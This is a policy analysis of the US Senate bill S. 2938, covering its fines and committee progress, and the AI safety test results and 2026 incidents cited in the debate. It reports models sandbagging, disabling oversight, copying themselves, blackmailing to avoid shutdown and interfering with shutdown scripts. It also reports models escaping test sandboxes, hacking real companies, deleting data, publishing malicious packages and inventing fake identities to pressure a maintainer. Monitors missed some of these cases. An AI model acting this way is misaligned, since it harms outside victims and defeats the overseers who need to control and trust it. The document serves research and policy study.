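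The bill mentions nationalization once, as an example of the options officials should propose if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". It defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. Many researchers would reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability, so AI could meet the bill's definition sooner than the name suggests.

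Reason found the clause ominous. MIRI welcomed it as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. Biometric Update reports that the senators defend the planning for extreme scenarios as a strength of the bill. The clause gives nobody the power to take over a company, but it might still make investors nervous. The senators could have asked for a study of every option without naming the most drastic one.

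### The fine

A developer that fails to participate, ignores a request or deploys without complying would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation, an amount that was the maximum in the Romney bill. A company that refused to hand over a model's weights would owe the fine even if the model was purely internal, provided it was for use in commerce.

Refusing for thirty days would cost at least $30 million. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $185 million a day. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would have been about 0.5% of that.

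Biometric Update considered the figure high enough to hurt even the largest companies and stop them treating it as a cost of doing business. That seems doubtful at the minimum rate, which a company with a very profitable model and a strong wish to keep its weights private could afford. The bill sets no maximum, so the fine might be far larger, but the senators did not say who would set it, what would justify more than the minimum, or whether the penalty is civil or criminal. They also left out the Romney bill's prison terms and its clause explicitly allowing the attorney general to go to court. The minimum could still put the start-up that retrained an open model out of business within days. A fine set as a share of revenue would treat large and small companies more evenly.

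### In committee

Senate leaders sent the bill to the Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, prefers light regulation and has proposed letting AI companies seek decade-long waivers from federal rules, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, lists the September 2025 referral as the latest action. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later.

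## Which test findings stood behind the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in 2025?

Hawley and Blumenthal did not name any test when they introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. Their press release, the memo they gave a reporter and the bill itself contain general warnings about AI but do not mention a specific study, system card or model. By then, several groups had published tests in which models deceived their operators or interfered with attempts to switch them off. Parts of the bill closely resemble that research, which suggests that the drafters may have read it.

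### What the sponsors said

In his office's announcement, Sen. Josh Hawley said the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market that "often lack basic due diligence and testing". Neither named a company, a product or an unreported risk. Blumenthal wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties, but did not mention deception or shutdown.

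According to the memo that Axios quoted, the programme would collect data on the likelihood of incidents "such as loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". This describes what officials would look for and gives no evidence that anyone had found it.

Romney's bill had opened with five findings, but the Senate text of S. 2938 has only a "sense of Congress" that AI brings opportunities and significant risks as it advances towards human-level ability in virtually all domains. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data for future regulation. In effect, the senators argued that the government should measure how likely these incidents were because Congress did not know.

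That argument is coherent even without an alarming test result, but it supports testing more than it supports making testing compulsory. CAISI was already testing models with the companies' consent, and neither senator explained in his statement why that was inadequate. A year later they had more specific evidence. Solender reports that in a September 2026 letter they cited AI agents hacking real websites and systems, and wrote that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

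### What the bill's supporters cited

Two advocacy groups that welcomed the bill did not cite tests either. In MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad Carson, said that Congress must get serious about federal oversight if Silicon Valley's innovators are right about what they are building and AI can supersede human intelligence.

In November 2025, MIRI published a post supporting the bill, written as its author's personal view. The author praised the bill for testing for loss of control, scheming, weaponisation and attacks on infrastructure, which he or she considered the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe for civilisation. The post cites no experiment in which a model did any of these things. The author argues that the government needs to know what companies are building before it can act, and that the bill would set a precedent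 for placing even small burdens on AI development.

Both groups worried mainly about systems more capable than any that existed, so no test could have settled the matter for them. Still, the omission is odd, because other members of Congress were already discussing the results. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz describes a June 2025 House hearing meant to cover competition with China, where Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was a witness. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. He also raised research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something activates them.

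### Two years of hearings

Blumenthal had worried about AI resisting shutdown long before anyone published a test of it. At a July 2023 hearing, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he listed an AI device "programmed to resist any turning off" among the potential dangers. He was describing a fear, and he acknowledged that a science-fiction image of a machine out of control had gripped his constituents.

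The witnesses gave him theoretical reasons to take it seriously. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that language models learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals, so nobody knows what objectives they have. He proposed a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, warned that people could lose control of superhuman systems. The only new test result in the opening statements came from Anthropic's biology study, which was about people misusing AI.

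Dario Amodei, who presented that study, also said it was not easy to detect every bad behaviour a system was capable of without first deploying it broadly, which complicates the case for the pre-release tests he wanted.

In September 2024, the sponsors heard a more specific finding from William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). He told the subcommittee that the company's new model, o1, was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He feared that without rigorous testing, developers might miss such an ability in a later model.

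A developer produced this test result and a witness cited it at a hearing that both senators led, but it is weak support for S. 2938. The result was about help for experts, who could already do much of the work, and OpenAI had found and published it without any law requiring it to. OpenAI's report on o1 also included an early finding by the testing organisation Apollo Research that the model was capable of simple scheming. Saunders did not mention this finding in his opening statement, though he warned that future systems might manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until deployment. Blumenthal similarly predicted that AI as smart as people would be capable of "deceiving us, manipulating us, and concealing facts from us". The two studies he added to the record were about AI and sexual images of children.

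The witnesses had better evidence about how companies behave. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board the two companies had set up. Saunders said OpenAI often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do. Hawley read out Sam Altman's earlier assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tested every system extensively, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said it could be, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and under what incentives.

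Hendrix's transcript therefore gives some support to Blumenthal's complaint about due diligence. Toner and Saunders had both left OpenAI after disagreements with it, and nobody from the company was on the panel to answer them. But Toner's example was specific and had already appeared in the press. Such evidence helps the case for a mandate because it suggests that companies don't stick to voluntary testing when it threatens a launch.

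Hawley held another hearing on 16 September 2025, thirteen days before he introduced the bill. Parents told his subcommittee that chatbots from Character.AI had sexually exploited their sons and encouraged self-harm. One boy had died by suicide at 14. A mother who testified as Jane Doe asked for safety testing and third-party certification of AI products before children could use them. Hawley said in his opening statement that, according to whistleblowers who had testified the week before, Meta had suppressed studies showing that its platforms harmed children (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025).

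That may be part of what he meant by "underreported". But S. 2938 would have done little for these families. Its list of adverse incidents does not mention children or self-harm, and the bill covers models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of who the customers are. The parents' testimony is an argument for a separate law on products for children.

### The definition of scheming

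The closest match between the bill and a published test is in the wording. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, published by London-based Apollo Research in December 2024, describes scheming in its abstract as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while "hiding their true capabilities and objectives". The definition in the Senate text includes "hiding its true capabilities and objectives".

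Someone who worked on the bill's definition had probably read Apollo's paper or something that quoted it. But they could have borrowed the definition without relying on the paper's results, and neither senator mentioned Apollo when introducing the bill.

Apollo's researchers tested six models in six kinds of scenario. They gave a model a goal and a routine task, and left files where it would find them while working. The files might reveal that the developers wanted something different from the model's assigned goal, or planned to replace the model. The researchers watched whether the model tried to switch off monitoring, copy itself over its replacement or mislead the people in charge. Every model except OpenAI's GPT-4o schemed in at least one scenario.

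One scenario tested whether models would do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The model had to answer arithmetic questions, and a file described the consequences of a good score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the questions right when a good score was in its interest, but only 34% when a good score would have led the developers to remove its mathematical ability. This complicates any testing law, because the model manipulated its own test result.

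Other behaviour was much rarer. OpenAI's system card for o1 reports that the model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of the relevant runs and to copy itself in 2%. Once o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

The main limitation is that Apollo often told the models to achieve their goal at all costs, so a model that switched off monitoring was arguably following orders too literally. Some models also schemed without that instruction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sandbagged even when it had not been given a goal. Apollo concluded that these models were capable of scheming but did not estimate how often they would scheme in ordinary use, so the study is closer to a capability evaluation than a propensity evaluation.

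S. 2938 would also not have covered at least one of the models that schemed. Meta says it trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold of 10^26.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic first described its blackmail scenario in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In June it published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, covering 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

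In the main scenario, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to serve the company's goals. It read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information, but it could send messages without approval.

The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not use blackmail in this scenario, but it did in 12% of runs of an adapted version. Instructions against such behavior reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

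Random variation can't explain these figures. With 100 runs, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how a model would behave in a real office with different emails. The runs reliably show how it responds to one set of emails, but very little beyond that. Anthropic said it knew of no case in which a model had behaved like this in actual use.

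Blackmail fits the bill's definitions less clearly than sandbagging does. The model made its threat openly, so in many runs it was not deceiving its operators, and the blackmail would not count as scheming on that ground. The blackmail would count as loss of control, because the model was pursuing a goal its operators had not intended and trying to prevent its own shutdown.

### The shutdown tests

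Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, announced the first results of its shutdown tests in May 2025. Its researchers gave each model a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received notice that its computer would shut down before it could finish. The model had enough access to the computer to prevent the shutdown.

When the researchers told OpenAI's o3 to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100 runs, compared with 79 of 100 without that instruction. In a paper that September, Palisade reported that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes interfered, and that the rate reached 97% in some conditions. A later version of the paper covers 13 models and more than 100,000 runs.

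Of the three sets of tests, Palisade's has the simplest connection to the bill, whose definition of loss of control includes a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The results are also easy to overinterpret, because small changes to the prompt had large effects. These included changes in wording and in whether the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's part of the prompt or the user's.

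Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, looked into why the models had resisted shutdown in July 2025. They suspected that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and had to guess which mattered more. When they told o3 clearly that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time. On that evidence, o3 was confused about its instructions and was not trying to survive.

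Palisade's researchers also doubted that the models wanted to survive in any human sense. They suggested that developers had rewarded the models in training more for solving problems than for following instructions. But they found that some newer models kept interfering with shutdown even when explicitly instructed to allow it. The reason also matters little to an operator who needs to stop a system, because the model keeps running either way.

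### Are the scenarios too artificial?

The usual objection to all three studies is that the testers wrote stories in which bad behaviour was the obvious next step. Anthropic conceded much of this. It had designed the first version of the scenario so that Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail someone or accept its replacement, and it reported that the model preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had more choices. In the June study, Anthropic acknowledged that placing so much important information close together might have led the models to use it, much as readers expect prominent details in a story to matter later. Language models' training data also includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

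Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*, published in July 2025. They argued that research on scheming, like the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language, relied on anecdotes, attributed human traits to its subjects too readily and lacked a clear theory of what it was testing. They recommended better controls and more careful language, but did not argue that the danger was imaginary. The criticism carries some weight because the institute itself tests models for dangerous behaviour.

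The testers replied that an artificial test can still reveal a real weakness. Engineers run crash tests, which are also artificial, to find weaknesses before an accident happens. Anthropic stressed that competitors' models had behaved similarly, so a quirk in one company's training was unlikely to be the cause. It also argued that businesses were giving models more access to sensitive information and more freedom to act.

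The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If it had only been playing along with an obvious story, the rate should have been higher in the runs it called a test. The researchers did not assign runs to the two groups, so a model already heading towards blackmail might have been more inclined to call the situation real. The comparison still undermines the view that the behaviour appears only because the model treats the scenario as having no real consequences.

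I would expect a sensible regulator to treat such results as a reason to look harder.

The crash-test comparison is also limited as a basis for law. Engineers know roughly how often cars crash and at what speeds, but nobody knows how often a deployed model encounters a situation like the one in Anthropic's emails. The bill would have the Energy Department estimate the likelihood of incidents, which a rate from a contrived scenario does not measure.

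### What testers found in newer models

On 17 September 2025, twelve days before the senators introduced their bill, OpenAI and Apollo reported that training had reduced the behaviour in these tests. They taught o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

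The models' reasoning had also become more likely to mention being tested. OpenAI and Apollo found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common, so part of the improvement might disappear in situations that did not look like tests.

Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. The new model almost never resorted to blackmail in the scenarios where Claude Opus 4 had done so. But in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, its output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model behaved worse in some cases.

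According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model because it so often saw the model recognise its tests. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

These later results weaken the simplest argument from the 2025 tests, that frontier models blackmail people when threatened, because the newer Claude models mostly did not. They strengthen the argument that a good score may show only that the model recognised the test. Anthropic could investigate that possibility because it had access to its model's internals, which outside testers usually lack. S. 2938 would let officials demand the weights and repeat the experiment themselves, which is a better reason for the bill's most intrusive power than any the sponsors gave in 2025.

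## How did the incidents of 2026 enter the argument?

In the 2025 tests that resembled the wording of S. 2938, models blackmailed fictional executives and interfered with practice computers, but in 2026 models under test broke into real companies' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed attacks on real targets between July and September, and members of Congress who had relied on general warnings began to cite specific incidents. The bills they promoted fit those incidents less closely than the members suggested.

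### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

AISI published its own capability tests of the model soon afterwards. In capture-the-flag exercises, the player breaks into a machine and retrieves hidden information. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level exercises 73% of the time, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results. No model could complete any of the expert-level exercises before April 2025.

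The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from the first reconnaissance to a complete takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later a newer version took over the first network in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it also took over a second network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first network could be luck, but taking over the second was a clear advance. Nobody was defending either network, so the tests did not show whether the model could beat a company's security staff.

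Anthropic's system card for the model described a test in which a researcher put it in a restricted computing environment and told it to try to escape. The model got out, reached the internet, emailed the researcher and published details of what it had done. Because the researcher had asked for the escape, the result is mostly evidence of what the model could do when told to, although Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) described the internet access as unauthorised.

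"It's here," Hawley told Raw Story in *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). He said legislation was needed and called S. 2938 "pretty modest".

The episode gave him better evidence of danger than he had when he introduced the bill. It was weaker evidence that companies would hide a danger, because Anthropic had announced this one and restricted its own product, though no law required it to.

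### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an unprecedented cyber incident and later published a long technical report.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the models in an environment without direct internet access. On 8 July some of them got online through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and broke into it between 10 and 13 July to look for those answers.

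According to OpenAI, the models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

Two models took part. An internal research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, had a smaller role.

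Hugging Face found the intrusion first and published an account on 16 July, describing an attack run entirely by AI agents. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to examine their own evaluation, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had stored. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate about the alert, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then.

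OpenAI had also had several earlier chances:

- In May, models in training began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, and some used it to get online. One internal team noticed.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July responders found that the models had taken administrator-level control of the service. They shut it down, fixed what they had found and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. The models were online again the next day.

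OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Its explanation for the behaviour is reward hacking, or getting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their messages. The models were also more likely to join the exchange the longer they worked. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the prototype had sometimes earned rewards for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that it probed the surrounding systems more as training went on.

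OpenAI described the incident as misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario. In follow-up tests, adding the instructions and software from its products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers but does not help much with research models, which had been working inside the company without those protections.

### Anthropic's four cases

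Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own records. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and within a day it had found three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. In September it disclosed a fourth case, which it had found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review.

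All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same contractor. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, reached a database holding several hundred rows of customer or business data, and deleted some records.
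- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic initially reached two of the organisations in the first three cases, and neither had noticed anything. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months.

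In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup. Claude had called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed it. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited what the model could see. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

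The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to identify a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this biased reasoning. It also faulted the models for recklessness, because they kept pursuing a narrow task when doing so could cause harm.

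One hopeful sign in the July report was that the newest of the three models stopped by itself. In the later experiments, that model usually continued its attack when researchers reran it from the same points.

In the 2025 blackmail tests, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better in the runs where it stated that it was being tested. Mythos 5, however, attacked real companies while stating that nothing around it was real. A tester therefore can't assume that suspecting a test makes a model behave better.

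Anthropic also acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning indicated that no real system was involved. Other filters, used in its public products, would have blocked the attack.

Anthropic pointed out some limits to the misbehaviour: each run involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned exercise, and no copy tried to hide what it had done. The company also searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing comparable. It agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access for its own investigation.

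### A government test goes wrong

AISI had its own incident that month. From 25 to 28 July it ran AI agents through two cyber challenges and deliberately gave them access to the live internet. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 attempts, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

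In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's account as quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

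AISI wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also asked readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Both comments seem right, since the testers had asked for hacking and removed safety filters, but nobody had asked an agent to invent people and use them against a stranger.

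Unlike OpenAI's prototype, Mythos 5 was already in use outside Anthropic. AISI said its test conditions did not reflect that commercial use, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The rates in these cases vary greatly with the setup. AISI's agents misbehaved in about 8% of attempts. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and most of those runs probably never reached a real system. The Energy Department, which would collect such rates under S. 2938, could truthfully report a very high or very low rate for the same model, depending on the conditions it chose.

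### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. They cited the Hugging Face attack, but it had not inspired the bill. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion (*Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

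The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut a system down, and would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

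If such an incident occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would not require anyone to test a model.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu and Moran said the bill addressed the problems caused by two recent incidents. One involved OpenAI, and the other was the June dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They said the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut those models down, although its order had covered only foreign nationals.

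Their announcement also gave an incomplete account of the OpenAI incident, stating that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had said two days earlier that a second, more capable model was involved, and in a later report it attributed most of the attack to that model. This matters for policy because readers would think a commercial product had carried out the attack.

The bill's definitions cause a larger problem. An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an identical attack would not appear to trigger the emergency power. OpenAI would have a good argument for not reporting the attack, because ExploitGym was plainly structured testing. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines red teaming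 as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the models had left theirs, but the bill does not define "structured testing". Adding a clause to cover tests that affect outside systems would fix this.

OpenAI also probably did not lack a kill switch. It could stop the evaluation at any time, and it did so once its staff understood what was happening. They had seen some of the same activity in June and decided to let the test continue.

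The sponsors kept using new disclosures after the bill was out. On 6 August, Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to pass it that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). He was right about the hacking, but the cases OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had disclosed by then all happened during tests, which his definition leaves out.

Supporters of the bill also referred to the older laboratory results. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute wrote in an endorsement that models in controlled testing had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to avoid being shut down. He did not name a study, but Apollo Research had reported both behaviours in December 2024.

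Others in Congress drew different lessons. Politico (2026) reported that the attack had pushed some lawmakers towards incident reporting and compulsory testing before deployment. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, House members suggested that the incidents might be a "canary in the coal mine" and asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings to establish what had caused them and whether the companies had been negligent.

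### The September letter

By mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal had specific events to cite when they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S. 2938. Solender quotes their central argument, that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" had removed any lingering doubt about the agents' ability to "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". They added that Congress could not delay much longer.

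The incidents only partly explain the timing. In the preceding days, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten human existence. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that a resigning Anthropic researcher's warning had startled some lawmakers into paying attention.

The senators' wording fits some of the evidence. "Swarms" describes OpenAI's case well, since many copies of the models shared messages, tools and stolen credentials. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The word does not fit Anthropic's cases, in which each copy of Claude worked alone. Hugging Face is a public website, but the attackers targeted its internal systems and left the public material intact.

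The claim about havoc is partly right. The spring tests had used networks without defenders, whereas Hugging Face had a security team and systems in daily use, so breaking into it is much stronger evidence of ability than any simulated takeover. But the team detected the attack and ended it within days, and the known damage was limited. Anthropic's models mostly used basic, well-known techniques, so their success reflects poor security at the targets as much as the models' ability.

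After describing the danger, the senators turned to the remedy, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The company reports support this claim well. OpenAI's staff saw a test going wrong and let it run. Anthropic's audits missed a serious fault in Mythos 5, and for months nobody there noticed an intrusion that was in the company's records. Both companies disclosed these failures voluntarily, but OpenAI did so only after a victim had gone public, and Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI.

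AISI's incident is harder to count as evidence for or against official testing. A government body observed dangerous conduct in a model that its developer had already released to customers, a result that could justify such testing. However, AISI got the model without a mandate, and its own experiment endangered outsiders. The incident supports government evaluation as a second check, but it also shows that officials can lose control of a test.

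### Hawley's hearing

Hawley had meanwhile opened an investigation into OpenAI. He sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Hawley, who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, also invited Altman to its hearing on 30 September. Altman declined, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

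By then the companies had disclosed attacks on government websites as well as private firms, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported. Hawley used the hearing mainly to promote a different remedy from the one in S. 2938. He argued that AI agents are products, and that a company that recklessly makes one should pay if the agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

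An advantage of liability in cases like these is that a victim such as Hugging Face could seek compensation even if the developer had never put the model on sale. Criminal prosecution is more difficult. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for people. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful.

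Blumenthal made the case for S. 2938 at the hearing. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that Congress could not simply rely on the companies' voluntary commitments. Most of the Republicans were more concerned about keeping up with China.

The most relevant advice came from Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, whose definition of scheming closely resembles the bill's. He recommended mandatory evaluations during a model's development and internal use, with evaluators embedded in the process. He also wanted companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used such records to reconstruct the incidents, and an evaluator with access to OpenAI's records in June could have read several weeks of warning signs.

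### Would S. 2938 have prevented the incidents?

The bill's ban on deployment would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because it applies when a developer gives someone access to a model outside its own custody, and OpenAI kept its prototype inside the company. Anthropic's cases arose in its pre-release evaluations. Customers already had Mythos 5 when AISI tested it, but bad results in federal tests would not have blocked its release, because S. 2938 sets no pass mark.

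Read literally, the ban applies when a company sends its model to an outside tester such as AISI, because that counts as deployment. Anthropic might therefore have had to comply with the federal programme before the British test could begin. That requirement would have helped only if American officials had spotted the problem first.

The duty to participate is more promising, because it begins when a company takes steps to start training a model above the compute threshold. If the OpenAI prototype exceeded that threshold, officials could have demanded the weights and details of the training in May, when the models were already finding ways to get online. OpenAI might have objected that the duty covers only models "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and that this one was for research. The larger obstacle is that officials would have had to request the information, and nothing in the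 bill would have alerted them to this model.

Even with access to the model weights, officials might have missed the behaviour. It appeared when models had very hard tasks, a long time to work and a shared place to leave messages. A short test with solvable problems would probably have shown nothing unusual. Anthropic admitted that it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

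Anthropic has since built one as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means. Officials could still use the design to compare models from different companies, which no single developer can easily do.

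More testing would also create more chances for an accident, and S. 2938 sets no rules for the Energy Department's own test networks. After its incident, AISI began adding live monitoring and finer network controls. A testing law could require both companies and the government to have these safeguards from the start.

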